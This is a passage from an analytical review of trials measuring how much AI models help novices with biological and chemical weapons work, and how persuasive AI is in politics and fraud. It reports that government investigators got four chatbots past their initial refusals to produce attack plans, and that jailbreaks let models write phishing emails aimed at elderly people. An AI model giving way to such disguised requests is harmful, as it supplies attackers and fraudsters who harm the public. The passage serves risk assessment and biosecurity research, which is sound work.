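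Anthropic has since become less sure of its conclusions. It now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, CB-1 for help with known kinds of weapon and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It believed a version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This worry differs from the one that led to ASL-3, because a well-resourced group already has trained staff, equipment and money.

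Anthropic reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for the next version, Claude Mythos 5.1. An outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, observes that this finding depends mostly on tests people ran by hand, in which the model failed to show strategic judgement or produce expert-level ideas. Such tests are slow, while new models arrive every few months. Automated tests are the alternative, but every new model now does very well on many of them, so they can no longer show which models are more dangerous. Epoch AI found that models had gone from mostly below human experts in early 2023 to clearly above them on most public multiple-choice biology tests.

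### Novices with several models

The most detailed published comparison comes from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that tests AI models and supplies training data. In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported how well people did on eight sets of biology tasks with or without access to several leading models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Earlier trials had given people one model at a time, but a real attacker could compare answers from several. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

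There were two small cohorts. The first had ten people from subjects such as English, philosophy and political science. They worked through written questions over two months, alternating between using the models and using only the web, so each person served as their own comparison. The second had 47 people with backgrounds in science or engineering who could program. Most of them did a single long task, either with the models or with only the web.

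Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but these figures are odds ratios. Odds are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so a 5% success rate gives odds of 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or a success rate of 0.219 / 1.219, about 18%. The success rate with the models was therefore about 3.6 times the rate without them (the risk ratio). At the ends of the interval, the success rate with the models would be about 12% or 27%.

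Novices with models scored much higher than the internet-only group on most of the tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virology laboratories, the scores were 0.277 and 0.051. On a test about human pathogens, they were 0.413 and 0.104. The widest gap was on one of the programming tasks, at 0.778 against 0.167.

The exception was a long virology task on which the internet-only group scored slightly higher, at 0.582 against 0.534, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the scientific paper on which the task was based. They suspect that the models had less to add because participants had to read the right literature but not find it. If they are right, much of the benefit on the other tests came from finding the relevant knowledge online. That would fit Nielsen's point that putting published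 knowledge together is real work, and it would weaken the argument that making information public is as good as giving it to someone directly. But the evidence is thin, because it comes from one task, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they accidentally left out part of the instructions and that the models sometimes refused to help.

Four of the tests also had scores from trained experts who could use the web but not AI. Novices with models beat the experts on three, including the virology test (0.277 against 0.222) and the human pathogens test (0.413 against 0.310). The experts did better in molecular biology, scoring 0.325 against the novices' 0.253.

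The comparison with experts is less fair than it looks, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time. The questions were also deliberately hard, and the experts got most of them wrong too. A novice who outscores a virologist on these questions has not gained a virologist's expertise.

Some of the novices were not typical either, since several had experience testing language models or writing instructions for them. Nobody was blind to the condition, because no placebo exists for a chatbot, and people who know they have the better tool may try harder. These problems could have inflated the effect, but they probably do not account for all of the gap between 5% and 18%.

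### People as a weak channel

The models often did better without the novices. The table compares average scores on four of the tests.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Human pathogens | 0.413 | 0.411 |
| Molecular biology | 0.253 | 0.492 |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 0.422 | 0.605 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 0.278 | 0.107 |

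In molecular biology, the novices using models achieved only about half of what the models could do. An operator can lose a correct answer by asking the wrong question, picking a weaker model, or rejecting the right answer. About 83% of the participants with models tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

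The novices were also overconfident. When people with models said they were 100% confident, their average accuracy was about 45%, compared with about 35% for the internet-only group. The models had improved both their answers and their judgement of those answers, but an operator who was completely sure of every step in a plan would still get about half of them wrong, at least if the steps were as hard as these questions.

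On Humanity's Last Exam, the novices did better than any single model, the best of which scored 0.211. The novices seem to have improved on the models' answers, perhaps by comparing several models or by noticing when an answer made no sense.

Testing a model alone can overstate how much it would help a beginner, while a trial with beginners can understate how much the model would help a more skilled user, or the same beginners after another year of practice. Uplift could rise without any new model as people learn to ask better questions and learn when to trust the answers.

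Agents could also remove the loss by carrying out steps themselves, so that the operator no longer has to understand the answer, copy it correctly or decide whether to believe it. This supports the view that the human operator is a temporary link, since on some tasks the person already performs worse than the model. But the test questions have known answers, and nobody marks the work in a real project. A test with fixed answers would hide the weaknesses that the notes list for Mythos Preview, such as poor judgement about which plans are feasible. An operator who deferred completely to the model would do well on the test but might still follow a plan that could never work.

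Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. They conclude that present safeguards hardly hinder this kind of use. That goes a little too far, because many of the questions resembled those in an ordinary biology exam, and a model has no good reason to refuse those. The researchers suggest that plausible but false answers might deter attackers better than refusals. A company that gave such answers would also mislead students and doctors, who ask many of the same questions.

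### The largest planning trial

The trial by Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, was far larger than any before it. They invited more than 7,000 people, of whom 527 each wrote a plan for an attack in one of the four CBRN categories. Every participant received a fictional attacker's life story, a target and a small budget. Experts in the relevant science and experts in terrorism and policing graded each plan four to six times in total, without knowing which plans had involved the model.

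The participants formed three groups. One planned with the internet alone, and one planned with the model, an unreleased system, from the start. The third planned with the internet on the first day and revised the same plan with the model on the second. This design let the researchers separate the model's effect on starting a plan from nothing from its effect on improving an existing one. The two effects were sometimes opposite.

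Gupta and colleagues set a demanding standard for what they call material uplift. On at least one measure, the gain had to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale, for both new and revised plans. They also tightened the significance test because they were making many comparisons, and at the usual level about one in 20 comparisons with no real effect will look significant by chance.

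Only the radiological plans met this standard. In the other three categories, the model did not clearly beat the internet. Graders rated the instruction as expert-level in 69% of the model-assisted chemical plans, 68% of the radiological ones, 26% of the nuclear ones and 19% of the biological ones. Without the internet-only group for comparison, these ratings would have made the model look about equally dangerous for chemical and radiological weapons.

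The 10% rule could also miss a real danger when success is rare. Graders put the average chance that a model-assisted biological plan would lead to the release of a weapon at about 7%. If the chance had been 3.5% without the model, the model would have doubled it, but the 3.5-point gain would fall well short of the ten points the rule requires.

Gupta and colleagues stress that the percentages are experts' opinions about plans that nobody carried out. They also report that Amazon then added training data aimed at the weaknesses they had found and updated its filters, and that in a repeat of the trial the model no longer met the standard for material uplift. The repeat tested the model with its new protections, so the first trial is a better guide to what someone might get if those protections failed.

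### A government test without a comparison group

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tested four popular chatbots at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan. It published the results on 18 November as *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (GAO-27-108814). According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026), the GAO used consumer versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and its investigators posed as ordinary users. They randomly assigned two chatbots to a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and the other two to an attack on the electrical grid.

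All four chatbots refused at first, but the investigators got around the refusals by disguising their requests and had a plan from each in less than 12 hours. The GAO checked the plans with experts and called them "largely viable". It withheld the prompts and the details that would help anyone repeat the exercise.

The plans contained mistakes. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers, and a proposed date on which the expected event was not taking place. In Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026), the GAO's Kevin Walsh describes the two bombing plans as free of hallucinations. This seems to conflict with the wrong date, since only the bombing plans gave exact dates. He may have meant only the technical instructions, which a bomb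 squad commander had checked.

The GAO's test had no internet-only group. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that Anthropic objected that the test could not measure uplift without one. The objection is self-interested but correct. The test is strong evidence that persistent users could get attack plans from these chatbots, but it does not show whether the chatbots were better than a search engine. The GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. Claims that the chatbots did in hours what would normally take weeks or months are therefore not based on measurement.

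It is also unclear how much of each plan came from the chatbot. The investigators assembled the plans from the chatbots' replies, outside sources and their own experience, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). Professional investigators can also recognise bad answers that many attackers cannot. The GAO agreed that it had run too few tests to reach statistical significance or rank the companies.

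The exercise gives a clearer result as a test of safeguards, which needs no comparison group. One company told the GAO that of more than 300 prompts, about a third had received harmless answers, a third refusals and the rest a redirection to something safer. Walsh replied that the investigators had still got what they wanted. Suppose each request independently has a 1% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one of 300 requests succeeds is then 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. A high refusal rate is therefore weak protection against someone who can keep asking, unless the company notices the pattern and closes the account. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended.

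All four companies said their products had improved since the spring. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of ChatGPT's responses on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported that Astra generally refused more often and gave safer alternatives. It also said Astra refused the prompts behind the three original responses that fell short of its policies. But the investigators had written those requests to get past an older model, and someone using Astra would see which requests it refused and try different ones.

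## Weapons skills in a laboratory: what the controlled trials found

The desk trials could not test whether someone who has planned a weapon can make it. Testing this requires a working laboratory, volunteers who will give up days or weeks, and a task that resembles weapons work but cannot hurt anyone. Few researchers have tried, and most of their studies had ten participants or fewer.

### A pilot study at Los Alamos

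Los Alamos National Laboratory ran one of the small studies with its own staff. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to make harmless bacteria produce a human protein. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. The work took about three days, and each day's step depended on the one before.

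Three of the five people with the model finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Those who failed could try again, after which the paper counts four successes with the model and three without. (Its description of the second attempts mentions only one further success in the internet-only group, which would make two.)

With only five people in each group, these results can't show whether the model helped. If it made no difference, a gap of two or more people in its favour at the first attempt would occur by chance about 26% of the time. The gap would have to be at least four people to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

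The design also made it harder to detect a difference between the groups. When participants got stuck, an expert gave them brief guidance, for example by helping them write another prompt. Four people in the internet-only group failed at the first attempt, compared with two in the other group, so this help may well have narrowed the gap. Romero-Severson and colleagues also concluded that the task was too easy. If most people can finish with the internet alone, a model has little room to improve the success rate.

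While preparing the study, the researchers let volunteers try a version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound. It often told them to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. The o1 model did not seem to have this problem, but participants complained that reading its long answers slowed the work down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues think studies of this kind should not aim for statistical significance, because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation. They would rather record in detail where each person succeeds or fails. That is a good way to find out how a model helps, but a government deciding whether to restrict a model also needs to know roughly how much it helps, and a study of ten people is too small to show that.

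### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a trial with 153 people recruited by Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most participants were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects, so they were novices in the lab but often not in biology.

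The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, in 39 sessions of four hours. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to the internet-only group, which could search the web, watch videos and read forums but not post questions there. The other 77 could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that companies use to block dangerous conversations. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before learning their group.

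The five tasks imitated the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. In the three core tasks, participants had to keep human cells alive through several generations (cell culture), join pieces of DNA into a ring that someone else had designed (molecular cloning), and get cells to produce a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself (virus production). The other two were a warm-up in handling tiny volumes of liquid and a final measurement.

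The staff supplied a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. Participants had to find a method and choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Scientists who did not know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the standard.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
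| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Final measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row shows the main outcome, which the researchers had chosen in advance. Four of the 77 people with models finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them. The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting novices' chances of finishing to about a quarter or multiplying them by more than two and a half.

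### Why nine completions settle so little

Only nine people finished, so a few chance successes or failures could have changed the result. If two more people with models had finished and two fewer without them, the counts would have been six and three, and the risk ratio about 2.

Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes. They assumed that about 19% of the internet-only group and 40% of the other group would finish, and 75 people in each group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. With the success rates they actually got, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, or from five people to nine or ten.

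The successes also seem to have come from the same few people. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so anyone who passed virus production and cloning had passed all three core tasks. If passing those two tasks were independent, the expected share passing both would be 0.18 × 0.16 = 2.9% with models and 0.12 × 0.18 = 2.2% without them, or about two people in each group. The actual numbers were four and five. A few able participants probably did well at everything, and random assignment happened to put slightly more of them in one group.

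The trial is therefore strong evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn ordinary novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks, but it does little to rule out a moderate benefit.

### Smaller signs of help

Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in an analysis they designed after the trial. In their statistical model, each participant has a general level of ability and each task has its own difficulty, and results on one task inform the estimates for the others. Because many more people passed the easier tasks, this analysis uses far more information than the nine completions alone.

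The researchers estimate that a novice with a model is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as a novice with only the internet. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so if their assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range. If 10% of novices could do some new task with the internet alone, the best guess is that about 14% could do it with a 2025 model, but the figure could plausibly be as low as 7% or as high as 26%. They put the probability that models help at all at 85.5%.

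The weakness of pooling the tasks is that success at pipetting may not predict success at harder ones. Cloning was the task where the internet-only group did better than the group with models, and its low success rate was a major reason there were few completions.

Modest gains could compound over a longer project. If a model made each of three independent steps 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole sequence would be about 2.9 times as likely to succeed (1.42³). But the pooled estimate for the three core tasks together is only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Most of the difference is probably because the models didn't help with cloning and the same people tended to succeed at every task.

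The researchers also split the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps and counted how many people got past each one. The group with models was ahead at every step except the last step of cloning. In Active Site's summary, which counts the steps differently, the group was ahead at 16 of 17. If each step were a separate coin toss, a result of at least 21 out of 22 would happen about once in 180,000 tries.

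The steps are not independent, however. Only people who passed a task's early steps could reach its later ones, so a small lead at the start carries through to the end. It is safer to treat the 22 steps as four tasks, and a given group would lead in all four by luck about one time in 16. Hong and colleagues' own analysis accounts for the order of the steps and gives, for each task, a probability between 81% and 96% that people with models got further. This is decent evidence that the models helped somewhat, mostly with getting started.

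The clearest benefit was in cell culture, where people with models succeeded about six days earlier and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference. This comparison needs more caution than the headline result because it excludes everyone who dropped out or missed too many sessions and is one of several the researchers made.

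Cell culture was also much easier than the researchers expected. Laboratories usually teach it in person, because beginners have to learn to keep everything sterile and to judge by eye whether the cells are healthy. Yet more than half of the internet-only group learned it without a teacher. This fits the view of Jia and colleagues that beginners can pick up basic laboratory skills in weeks. Completion rates for cloning and virus production were low, however, so these basics were not enough for the whole sequence.

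### What forecasters had expected

Before the results came in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the trial's main result. Parry and colleagues compared the median forecasts with the actual result.

| Forecasters | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
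| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial was large enough to show that the typical forecast, a 27% success rate, was wrong. At that rate, about 21 of the participants with access to models would have finished the core tasks, but only four did.

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for beginners. But they also expected the smallest relative benefit, a rise from 30% to 40%. That ratio of 1.33 is almost exactly what the pooled analysis later estimated for the core tasks, so they misjudged the novices' skill more than the help the models gave. There were only 17 virologists, and Parry and colleagues warn that the differences between the groups of forecasters are noisy.

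After learning the result, most forecasters lowered their expectations for a repeat of the trial. Their median forecast was that 7% of people with 2026 models would complete the core tasks, rising to 11% in 2030. These forecasts may be too low, because people who have just overestimated something often overcorrect, and the forecasters had only the completion counts, not a detailed account of why participants had failed.

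### Wrong advice and unskilled hands

Participants with access to models sent them an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded a picture, so the models could not see their cells or equipment. Those who used the models more were not more successful at cell culture. Between weeks two and eight, participants with models came to find them less helpful, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most useful resource.

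Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations. Novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and they may learn manual techniques better by watching someone than by reading. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong" (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*). In the same article, the virologist Michael Imperiale says that producing a deadly agent takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus.

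Better models might help a great deal if the main problem were wrong answers, but not much if it were poor manual skill. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND tried to separate the two. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the transcripts and laboratory notebooks of the group with models.

They concentrated on one planning step in the cloning task, choosing which pieces of DNA to join and by what method. This step requires no laboratory skill, because the answer can be worked out from the sequences. In the original count, 60 of the 77 participants asked for materials, and 56 of those asked for the right ones. Only 12 went on to make the correct DNA. It looked as if most participants had known what to do but failed at the bench.

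But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of which were correct. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks to see what each person had used in the last attempt.

| Among the 60 who asked for materials | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong pieces | 4 | 27 |
| Right pieces, wrong method | not counted | 4 |
| Choice that could have worked | 56 | 29 |
| Made the correct DNA | 12 | 12 |
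| Success rate among those whose choice could have worked | 21% | 41% |

The same 12 successes appear in both columns, and they are 21% of 56 and 41% of 29. The 27 people with the wrong pieces and the four with the wrong method could not have succeeded at any level of manual skill, so their failures are not evidence of how skilled they were.

Rodriguez and colleagues say that the rate could be "as high as" 41%, because the 29 people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work than the other 31. If a faultless adviser had led those 31 to the right choice and they had done as well as the 29, the group of 60 would have had about 25 successes instead of 12. If all 31 would have failed anyway, the number would still be 12. The true number probably lies between these, so errors at one planning step may have prevented anywhere from zero to about 13 successes.

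The recount weakens the argument that a lack of tacit knowledge explains the trial's result, because planning errors stopped about half of the people who got as far as choosing materials for this task. Manual skill could still explain many of the failures, since 17 of the 29 people who chose workable materials failed anyway. The 41% success rate among those 29 applies only to this task. Participants also had to learn to produce a virus, and only 18% of the group succeeded at that.

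SecureBio has a view in this dispute, and Mak also co-wrote the essay by Jia and colleagues. But the recount is hard to dismiss because it rests on what participants wrote in their notebooks at the time. It is also consistent with Hong and colleagues' own observation that the models often gave wrong answers in the cloning task.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes the team found, and that they cope much better with badly written prompts than the 2025 models did. Both improvements would help novices most. Better answers do not guarantee better laboratory results, though, because a participant still has to ask the question, believe the answer and carry it out.

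Repeating the trial with newer models is the obvious way to find out, but nobody appears to have published a repeat as of December 2026. In a post for METR, Luca Righetti, another senior author of the Active Site trial, explains part of the delay. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is comparable to the cost of a leading biology benchmark, but it took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Four new frontier models came out while it was running.

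Righetti proposes running large trials about every six months to check whether the quicker tests companies run in between are still reliable. He accepts that this works only if a company can correct a mistake later. If a trial finds that a model on a company's own servers is dangerous, the company can tighten its safeguards, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

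He also warns that a trial measures both what the model knows and how well people use it. People may become better at using models, and other companies may build tools that make them easier to use, so the 2025 result could understate how much the same models would help a determined person today.

Other differences between the trial and a real attack would affect the chance of success. An attacker's chance would be lower because he would have to find a laboratory and buy materials, both of which Active Site provided, and do every step in one continuous project, while the participants worked on separate tasks, some of them simplified. But he could also work for longer than 156 hours, study in the evenings and ask questions on forums, none of which the trial's rules allowed, and he might care more about the outcome than students on an hourly wage with a bonus for staying to the end. These things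 would raise his chance. None of these differences shows how much more a model would help him than the internet would.

### Whether novices are the right people to test

One critic of the Active Site trial thinks it tested the wrong people. Someone who already knows biology can ask precise questions, spot a bad answer and use a good one, so trained people should benefit from improving models before novices do. If a company waits for novices to succeed before it adds safeguards, trained people may already have had dangerous help for years.

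The critic adds that past attackers were seldom beginners. Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology, and the likely culprit in the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States was a senior biodefence researcher. Aum is a less clear example, because a degree doesn't guarantee relevant experience, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that the people who worked on the cult's biological weapons had almost none. The anthrax case is a better example, but the suspected attacker already had so much expertise that a chatbot might have added little.

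One reply to this argument is that novices are far more numerous. Suppose that one person in a million would kill millions if he could. A country of 300 million people would then have 300 such people. The expected number among its roughly 200,000 holders of biology doctorates would be 0.2, which means about a one-in-five chance that there is even one.

On those figures, an expert's attempt would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice's for the two groups to be equally dangerous. In the Active Site trial, about 6% of novices finished the core tasks, so even an expert who was certain to finish them would be only about 17 times as likely to succeed. But those were practice tasks in an equipped laboratory. If a novice's chance of building a complete weapon is one in 100,000, an expert needs a chance of only 1.5% to reach the 1,500-fold difference. The argument from numbers is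 therefore strong only if novices have a realistic chance of finishing, which is what the trials are meant to test.

Neither side says much about people with some laboratory training. If American universities keep awarding about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science a year, they will produce 2.6 million graduates in 20 years. If one in a million of those graduates wanted to cause mass deaths, that would be two or three people. They would have specific gaps in their knowledge, which a model might fill. Half of the Active Site participants studied biological subjects, but few had much laboratory experience, so the trial does not cover this group either.

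A review of the published uplift trials found only two that tested people in a laboratory, the Los Alamos pilot and the Active Site trial, and both used novices. In desk-based testing, people with doctorates gained more from GPT-4 than students did, although neither gain was statistically significant. It is unknown whether this pattern holds in a laboratory.

Experts are hard to study because they differ so much. A researcher with three years of practice and a professor with 20 are both experts, and if one group happened to get more of the professors, the comparison would be misleading. The critic proposes that each expert do one task with the internet alone and a similar task with a model as well, so that researchers can compare the same person's results with and without the model. Half of the experts would use the model on the first task and half on the second.

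This would remove most of the problem but create another. Someone who learns a technique from a model in the first task keeps it for the second, so the comparison with the internet alone would understate the benefit for people who started with the model. A commenter on the proposal thinks ordinary random assignment would be enough with about 100 experts. Finding 100 experts who can spare several weeks would be much harder than recruiting students, and Righetti expects studies of expert teams to need more oversight as well, because the work such teams could do is more dangerous. He wants researchers to start testing designs for such studies now.

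## Persuasion and fraud

Unlike growing a virus, persuasion and fraud require no manual skill. To steal a pensioner's savings, a swindler needs a convincing story, a way to reach her and a way to collect the money. A language model can supply the story and keep it up for weeks in any major language. In the stage model of a harmful project, the terms for materials and manual skill are therefore close to 1.

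Failure is also cheap. A ruined cell culture costs an attacker days, and a refused order for materials may bring the police to his door. An email that nobody answers costs almost nothing. If each approach costs *c*, succeeds with probability *p* and brings in *L* on average, fraud pays whenever

*p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose an email costs a fraudster one cent to write and send, and each success brings in $500. He makes a profit if more than one recipient in 50,000 falls for it. A model that fails nearly every time can still be useful to him, whereas a weapons adviser that failed that often would be worthless.

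The operator is left with choosing the targets and collecting the money. But low costs help him only if a model's words change what people do, and researchers have tested this most thoroughly with political opinions.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind. The researchers recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, who rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Participants then discussed the statement with one of 19 language models that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. The statements covered 707 positions, and a comparison group had no persuasive conversation.

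The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by 9.4 points, averaged over all the models and instructions. A conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, moved people about 41% further than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Tailoring an AI's arguments to information about each person, which many people fear, added less than half a point to their persuasive effect. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 points. Instructing a model to concentrate on facts and evidence did more, producing a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could.

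Training a model specifically to persuade also worked. The researchers used past conversations to build a second model that predicted which reply would change a person's mind most. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o. For misuse, this result matters more than the scores of the largest models, because an operator can run a small model privately.

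Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims from the conversations, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims accurate. But a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was only 62% accurate when told to concentrate on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. With the combination of model, training and instructions estimated to be most persuasive, the shift was 15.9 points and about 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

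The false claims do not seem to have made the model more persuasive. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of checkable claims, true or false, predicted persuasiveness, and a model that makes more of them may also get more of them wrong. Unlike an honest campaign, a fraudster has no reason to correct the errors.

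### Debate champions and professional fundraisers

A model that is more persuasive than a leaflet might still be less persuasive than a skilled person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. Each target exchanged typed messages with either a person or a model and was not told which.

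The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to 56 competitive debaters. All of the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted for the ten policy questions they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how much each group changed opinions, compared with a non-political conversation.

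| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen survey workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament for survey workers | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 12.9 |

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to a model ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% in the human groups.

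The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their gain in persuasiveness was small and not statistically significant. In the same experiment, the models still led them by about four points.

The models' lead seems to come more from how much they write, and how quickly, than from special insight into people. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and pace, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

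The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

People may change an answer on a survey more easily than they give away money, so the last experiment used real donations. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, which had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence.

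This is the basis for the claim that AI was more than three times as effective as professionals. The ratio is uncertain, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 15-pence gap is much more certain, with a range of about 11 to 18 pence. Typing may also have put the canvassers at a disadvantage, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that people might do better in speech or face to face.

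### Attention outside a paid survey

Everyone in these experiments chose to take part and was paid. Voters can ignore a message from a campaign's chatbot, and most probably will. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) themselves doubted that people would keep up such demanding conversations outside a survey.

Suppose a chatbot writes to a million people and 1% of them stay for a full conversation. If those 10,000 people move by 12.9 points, the average shift across the million is only 0.13 points. A campaign that reaches more people with a weaker message could easily do better.

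The effect also fades. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants from the first three of the 2026 experiments for their opinions again, typically about ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who replied, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the original one.

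However, participants in the 2025 experiments stayed for seven exchanges on average, though they could have left after two and still received their fee. They evidently did not find the conversations a chore, although people who sign up for surveys may be unusually willing to discuss politics with a machine.

Opinions about candidates may also be harder to change than opinions about policies. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an American experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. In a real election, rival campaigns can use the same models against each other, so some of the effect may cancel out.

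Attention is a much smaller problem for a fraudster. He needs to find only a few people who will keep talking, rather than persuade the average person, and he can drop everyone else. The effect also has to last only until he has the money. The doubts about attention are therefore a good reason to expect AI to affect elections less than the experiments suggest, but they offer little reassurance about fraud.

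### Phishing and romance scams

Phishing means sending a message that seems to come from a trusted source to steal a password, money or other information. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, tested whether six leading models would help with phishing, and found that some methods of bypassing refusals worked almost completely on several of them. They then sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers and deceived 11% of them.

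With a group this small, the true rate could be from about 6% to 18%. Even at 6%, phishing would be extremely profitable by the earlier break-even calculation, although volunteers in a study may be less suspicious than people at home.

However, the 11% does not measure uplift, because that would require a comparison with emails people wrote without AI. If those emails had also deceived 11%, the model would have saved the fraudster time without making him more convincing. That would still help someone who sends thousands of messages.

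Romance-baiting scams take far longer than phishing. A scammer befriends or courts someone online for weeks or months, then steers the victim into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations in South-East Asia. Most were low-level scammers, and most of those were victims of human trafficking.

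Scam operations divide the work into making contact, building trust and taking the money. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on the first two stages, mostly typing messages from scripts. Senior staff took over once a victim trusted the scammer.

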